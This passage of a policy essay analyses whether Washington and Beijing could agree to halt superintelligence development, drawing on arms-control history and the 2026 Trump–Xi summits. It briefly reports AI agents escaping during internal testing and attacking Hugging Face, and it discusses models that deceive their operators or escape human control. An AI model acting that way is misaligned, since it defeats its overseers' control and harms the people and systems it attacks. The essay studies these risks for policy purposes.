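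Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, and a president could order American tests to stop. Frontier AI comes from private companies that have investors, customers and lobbyists. Civilians gave up almost nothing when nuclear tests stopped, but stopping AI development would mean giving up future medicines and profits. The closest precedent is probably the great powers' failure to limit aircraft between the world wars.

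Software also makes it hard to prove that anyone has disarmed. American and Soviet crews destroyed missiles in front of inspectors, who could count the wreckage. But a company can delete a model in front of inspectors and keep a copy somewhere else. In this respect AI is more like a biological weapon, because someone can regrow a pathogen from a frozen sample. A large model still needs a lot of chips to run, though.

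Zaidi and Dafoe add that extra nuclear weapons lose much of their value once a country is sure it could retaliate after an attack. They see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. Rival powers might therefore be less willing to accept parity in AI than in nuclear weapons, because each could still hope to pull ahead.

The danger that a superintelligence would turn on its makers is a stronger reason to halt than anything in the nuclear record. The nearest parallel is fallout, because American and Soviet tests exposed each country's own citizens to it, and both governments agreed to stop the tests that spread it. But anyone could measure fallout, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe warn that accident risks from AI may seem subtle or fantastic. Even an obvious danger may not be enough, since the Baruch Plan failed despite the destruction of Hiroshima.

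### What a few famous treaties can show

These cases are a poor sample because governments mostly sign agreements they expect to be able to keep, which makes restraint look easier than it is. Most arms races never reached a serious negotiation, and the proposals that officials quickly dismissed have been forgotten. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, notes that much of the discussion is about technical problems of compliance, and examines the prior question of why adversaries negotiate at all.

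Counting treaties can also make restraint look harder than it is, because it leaves out weapons that governments gave up without a treaty. Nixon's decision on biological weapons would have been restraint even without a treaty. All five cases involve the same two rivals within about 40 years, so they are far from independent evidence. Zaidi and Dafoe treat their own case as a single observation, and recommend studying how officials reasoned and reacted more than whether the plan succeeded.

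Only the Baruch Plan would have required a rival to give up a technology that both sides already believed was decisive, and it failed. These cases don't settle whether such an agreement is possible. The Baruch Plan was a single attempt, made in the months when the Cold War was beginning, and in each of the later successes both countries kept enough nuclear weapons to destroy each other.

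## What Washington and Beijing have said and done

By early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government had publicly proposed to halt superintelligence development, and neither had promised to limit how capable its own country's AI could become. The agreements they had made left both free to race. They had agreed to discuss the risks of AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and, according to American officials, to keep humans involved in military decisions.

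Public statements are weak evidence of what leaders believe. A US president who feared superintelligence might keep boasting about winning to get better terms from Beijing, and a Chinese leader who meant to build it might talk about safety to get export controls lifted. Rules and spending are harder to fake, so they are better evidence when they conflict with public statements.

### The American policy of staying ahead

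The White House's *ICYMI* (2026), a web page promoting an interview that Trump gave in Shenzhen, has a menu of the government's top priorities. "Lead the World in SI" comes first, above the economy and national security.

In November 2025, Trump warned that China could "easily catch" the United States if every American state wrote its own AI rules, and he called for a single federal standard, according to International Business Times UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that could control or stifle the technology, which he called "almost completely good" with "some bad elements". VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported the remarks in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military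 SI*.

After the summit he told Fox News that he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, The Epoch Times). A halt would fail that test more clearly than almost any other policy, because much of what investors pay for an AI company reflects their expectations of models that don't exist yet.

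On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, according to the Associated Press. It is the best-known American safety measure of the autumn, but no court can enforce it, and a company could comply fully and still train the largest model it could afford. China is not a party to the accord and gets no assurance from it.

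The administration's binding measures are mostly aimed at China. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, says the restrictions cover overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. Such rentals had been one of the main legal ways for Chinese developers to use chips they could not buy. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said Nvidia's H200 was still the best chip China could buy, and only with a licence. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling none, though he said China would then make its own.

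The chip controls slow China's development without its consent, which makes them part of a race. They could still help bring about or verify a halt. To enforce the November rule, American officials will need to know who is renting chips abroad, and inspectors checking a halt would want much the same information. Washington could also offer to relax the controls in return for Chinese restraint. It has not publicly offered this so far, and an American president who eased the controls would give up part of the lead he had promised to keep.

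Bessent gave another argument for staying ahead on 20 November, when he told CNBC that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their technological lead. Anthropic had made a similar argument after hackers misused Claude. Now that the Treasury secretary is making it too, a wave of AI-assisted attacks could easily push American policy further from a halt.

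### The Chinese policy of control and access

Xi Jinping talks about safety more readily than Trump. Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that he urged AI safeguards again at the White House on 24 September, while Trump resisted curbs. In Shenzhen, Xi asked the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper relaying the official news agency, Xinhua.

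Human control is a weaker demand than a halt. It rules out a superintelligence that escapes its makers' control, but a government that believed it could control one would be free to build it. Xi has not said publicly who would have to prove that a system was controllable, or whether work should stop until then. MIRI's proposed treaty would prohibit large training runs until governments are satisfied, whereas a principle of human control alone would let developers continue until something goes wrong.

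China also wants access to American technology. In Washington, Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He was almost certainly objecting to export controls. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the chip rule of 16 November. A halt that left the controls in place would keep China behind the United States and short of chips for ordinary uses, so Beijing would probably ask the United States to lift them as part of any deal.

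The two presidents had agreed to base relations on "respect, fairness and reciprocity", and the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, said after the September summit that fairness included not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Applied to AI, this principle would rule out any attempt to win a decisive strategic advantage. But Wang was describing the relationship as a whole, and the country that is behind gives up little by accepting such a principle.

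It is less clear whether Beijing is racing for superintelligence or mainly wants to use AI widely in its economy. Mazarr found that most Chinese experts expect a gradual contest, and China's recent diplomacy fits that view. At the Shanghai conference, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the Global South, according to Asia Times (2026). Such partnerships can spread Chinese products and standards, but they do little to bring superintelligence closer.

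Chip purchases also give some evidence of how soon Beijing expects superintelligence to matter. Bessent says that Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because China is building its own chip industry. If he is right, China is giving up computing power now for independence later, whereas a government that expected superintelligence to be decisive within a few years would presumably want every good chip it could get, whoever made it. But Chinese buyers might instead be avoiding chips whose licences Washington could cancel, or might prefer smuggled and rented chips that don't appear in official counts. Bessent also has a reason to play down Chinese demand, since low demand suggests that his government's restrictions lose American companies few sales.

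On balance, China seems to want to stay close to the frontier and depend less on American suppliers. That doesn't rule out a later attempt to build superintelligence, and a secret state project would leave little trace in speeches or licensed orders. If Beijing isn't seriously trying to build superintelligence now, it would give up less by agreeing to a ban. But it would also have less reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres to guard against something it considers remote.

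Each government's view of the other makes restraint harder to propose. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) reported before the Washington summit that each side saw the other as the problem. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators said the Trump administration wanted the AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. An American official could likewise dismiss Xi's safety proposals as a way to loosen export controls. Either government might therefore treat a sincere offer to halt as a sign of weakness and wait for better terms.

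### Two accounts of the September agreement

At the Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed AI and agreed to start talks between their governments. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the meeting, reportedly planned for September, as the first American-Chinese dialogue on AI under Trump. The Biden administration held one in Geneva in May 2024. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists at Stanford, calls the promise of the new channels uncertain.

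US and Chinese teams discussed AI in September, during trade consultations just before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive". On 24 September, before he met Xi, Trump said that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report. Xi asked for safeguards the same day, so Trump's description of the Chinese position was at best incomplete. Both men may still have been content to leave the summit without binding rules.

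After the visit, each government published its own list of results. The Korea Times quotes the American fact sheet. China's foreign ministry issued its list as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), and the Mexican newspaper El Imparcial printed it in Spanish as *China y Estados Unidos Alcanzan Ocho Resultados y Entendimientos* (2026).

| | White House fact sheet | Chinese list |
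|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China-US dialogue on AI |
| State of the talks | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | Agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel | Agreement to set up a bilateral communication channel |
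| What to call the technology | "Super intelligence" instead of AI | No such item |

The lists agree on nearly everything of substance, which is some evidence that the two governments understood the deal the same way. The main difference is that the White House presented Trump's preferred name for AI as an agreed result, but the name is missing from China's eight points.

The dialogue commits each government to exchange views. A government could attend every session and describe the risks frankly while still approving larger training runs. Neither list contains a limit on compute or capability, a promise to admit inspectors, or a deadline for the talks to produce anything.

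The incident channel could do more in a crisis, but its terms are vague. Some people have compared it to the Cold War telephone link between Washington and Moscow. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had entered a Chinese network instead, American officials could have warned Beijing only after OpenAI had noticed and told them. A government that wants a useful channel therefore needs a domestic rule requiring companies to report such incidents quickly.

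The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible, according to Global Times' *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). This agreement was not among the eight outcomes and wasn't specifically about AI. But if an accident looked like a deliberate attack, it might be as valuable as the AI channel, because the officers deciding how to respond would already be in contact. CBS News reports that analysts saw no major breakthrough at the summit but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

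Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in prepared remarks on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

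Of these plans, the exchange of testing methods would be the most useful preparation for a halt, because common tests might narrow disagreement about the danger. If American and Chinese evaluators both found that a certain kind of model deceived its operators, neither government could easily dismiss the result as foreign propaganda. However, testing models "before their release", as Bessent described, leaves a large gap. OpenAI's agents escaped during internal testing, and a company can use a model to automate its own research without ever releasing it. Neither government has said what it would do about a model that failed.

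### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss, so they can have spent only a small part of that time on AI. The Korea Times had expected this meeting to be the "next exchange" promised in September. If it was, the specialists who would have to compare testing methods had little chance to do so.

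The next day Bessent announced an understanding about military AI. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He also said that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Taken literally, the first rule would require a person to take part every time a ship's defences used AI to choose which incoming missile to shoot at. The second would require a person only for larger actions, such as an attack on another country. Later in the interview Bessent spoke of "no major military operation" starting without a human, which suggests he meant the second, narrower rule.

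VOA reports that the understanding did not appear in any of the written statements issued after the talks. In the Chinese foreign ministry's account, Xi called for human control and Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but the account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work. Xi may have agreed to exactly what Bessent described, but if China later deployed an autonomous weapon that Washington disliked, American officials would have no written agreement to cite.

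An earlier agreement, in November 2024, was clearer. Joe Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments reported it. The Shenzhen understanding would cover far more decisions, so it is more ambitious and much harder to check. An outside observer can't tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or simply approved it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless their governments defined which decisions must stay with humans.

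Even a precise and well-monitored version of the understanding would not slow the development of superintelligence, because it would govern only how armed forces use AI. Companies could keep training more capable models for every other purpose. Bessent insisted that the understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead.

Trump's own announcement could prove more important if he adds specifics. On 20 November he told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". He joked that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". KJZZ, which carried the report from National Public Radio, calls this a new move for Trump and notes that he did not say what the guardrails would contain or when the two sides would negotiate them. He also told NBC that he and Xi thought safeguards were a good idea, at least on a minimal basis.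 When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*, which credits Reuters.

This was a change of tone from September, when he had wanted to leave AI where it was. It does not contradict his attack on "globalist" regulation, since a bargain between two presidents would not be global. But Frudd reports that at the same press conference he repeated that "whoever wins SI wins". A leader who thinks that can accept guardrails that make winning safer, but he would have to think differently about what winning brings to accept one that stopped both sides from winning.

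### Pressure at home

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, have favoured selling American chips to China. Bessent has been more hawkish.

Some of the strongest warnings come from inside the AI companies. On 22 November, Alexandr Wang of Meta, a co-author of the original MAIM paper, published an essay called "Superintelligence is Arriving". According to VOA, he opposed a "handover" of society to AI and wrote that researchers would have to depart from the "default path" to avoid one. Meta is nevertheless one of the companies on that path. An executive, like either government, can believe the race is dangerous and still expect that dropping out alone would only help a competitor.

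Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, responded to Wang's essay by calling on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence". She said it could not wait until 2027. This is an unusually direct call for a halt from an elected American politician, but she made it in a social media post, and a law passed in response would stop only American companies. Two much more modest bills, which Senator Mark Kelly introduced in June, would preserve human accountability and judgment in the use of military AI. Congress has passed neither. A formal treaty with China would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate. A president could make an executive agreement without that vote, but a later president could abandon it more easily.

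The armed forces of both countries have reasons to want more AI. Frudd reports that on 30 September Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones. Seven weeks later, Trump and Xi reached their understanding about keeping humans involved. Liao says that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Requiring a human decision slows this down, so commanders on both sides will probably press for a narrow reading of the understanding. They might resist a halt less than expected, because they could keep existing systems, but each side would worry that the other was still training better ones.

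American voters seem more uneasy about AI than Chinese citizens are. A poll published in November 2025 by the public relations firm Edelman put trust in AI at 87% in China and 32% in the United States, according to International Business Times UK, which doesn't give the wording of the question. Trust in AI is a poor measure of support for a halt. People might distrust chatbots and want better privacy laws but have no opinion about superintelligence, or trust chatbots and still oppose building something no one could control. Chinese respondents may also be more careful about what they tell a pollster.

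Data centres have had a more visible effect on American politics. KJZZ reports that voters from both parties showed their opposition to unrestrained construction in November's midterm elections, and critics complain of noise and environmental damage. Trump replied that communities should make the companies pay but shouldn't shut the projects out. If local opposition did block many of them, it would unintentionally slow American development without slowing China's. But the critics object to the buildings, so quieter data centres in the desert might satisfy them while training the same models.

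Trump also said he would penalise American companies for building data centres abroad. This might help a future halt, because companies could not escape it as easily by moving abroad. But it would hinder Plan A, since Kokotajlo would place some American data centres within China's reach.

Xi faces fewer obstacles at home. He has no opposition party to persuade, and Chinese technology companies can't openly campaign against his decisions. The Communist Party's concern with control could lead him either to halt or to race. A party that allows no rival centre of power has good reason to fear a machine that nobody commands, and Xi may be sincere when he repeats his phrase about human control. But the party would also find a superintelligence it could control extremely useful for staying in power.

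Beijing's concern with control would also make inspections difficult. In September, Wang Yi said that "respect" included respect for each country's social system and development path. Foreign officials who read training data, interviewed researchers and protected whistleblowers would be working inside that system. China could agree to a ceiling on large training runs more easily than to the research restrictions MIRI wants, because inspectors can check chips without asking Chinese scientists to report on their own government.

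### The Miami summit

The leaders' next chance to make the guardrails specific is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend and the two would meet there, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). RIA Novosti's *Трамп анонсировал визит Си Цзиньпина на саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reported the announcement on 5 December. In September, both governments said the leaders intended to attend each other's summits.

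*G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) reports that the United States, as host, has cut back the formal G20 agenda, so the summit serves largely as a backdrop for the two presidents. That would give them time to talk, but trade is the more urgent topic. Their tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027, and they have yet to settle proposed tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction. George Chen, a consultant, told Ng that both sides might prefer to start with something relatively easy, such as farm trade, and build trust before taking on AI and chips.

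The Miami meeting could still produce a written version of the military understanding, or a list of incidents that each side must report. Either would improve on what the two governments have now. A first step towards a halt would have to go further and name a kind of AI development that both countries would stop, even if the limit were so high that no company had yet reached it. Plan A recommends, but does not forecast, such a deal in 2029.
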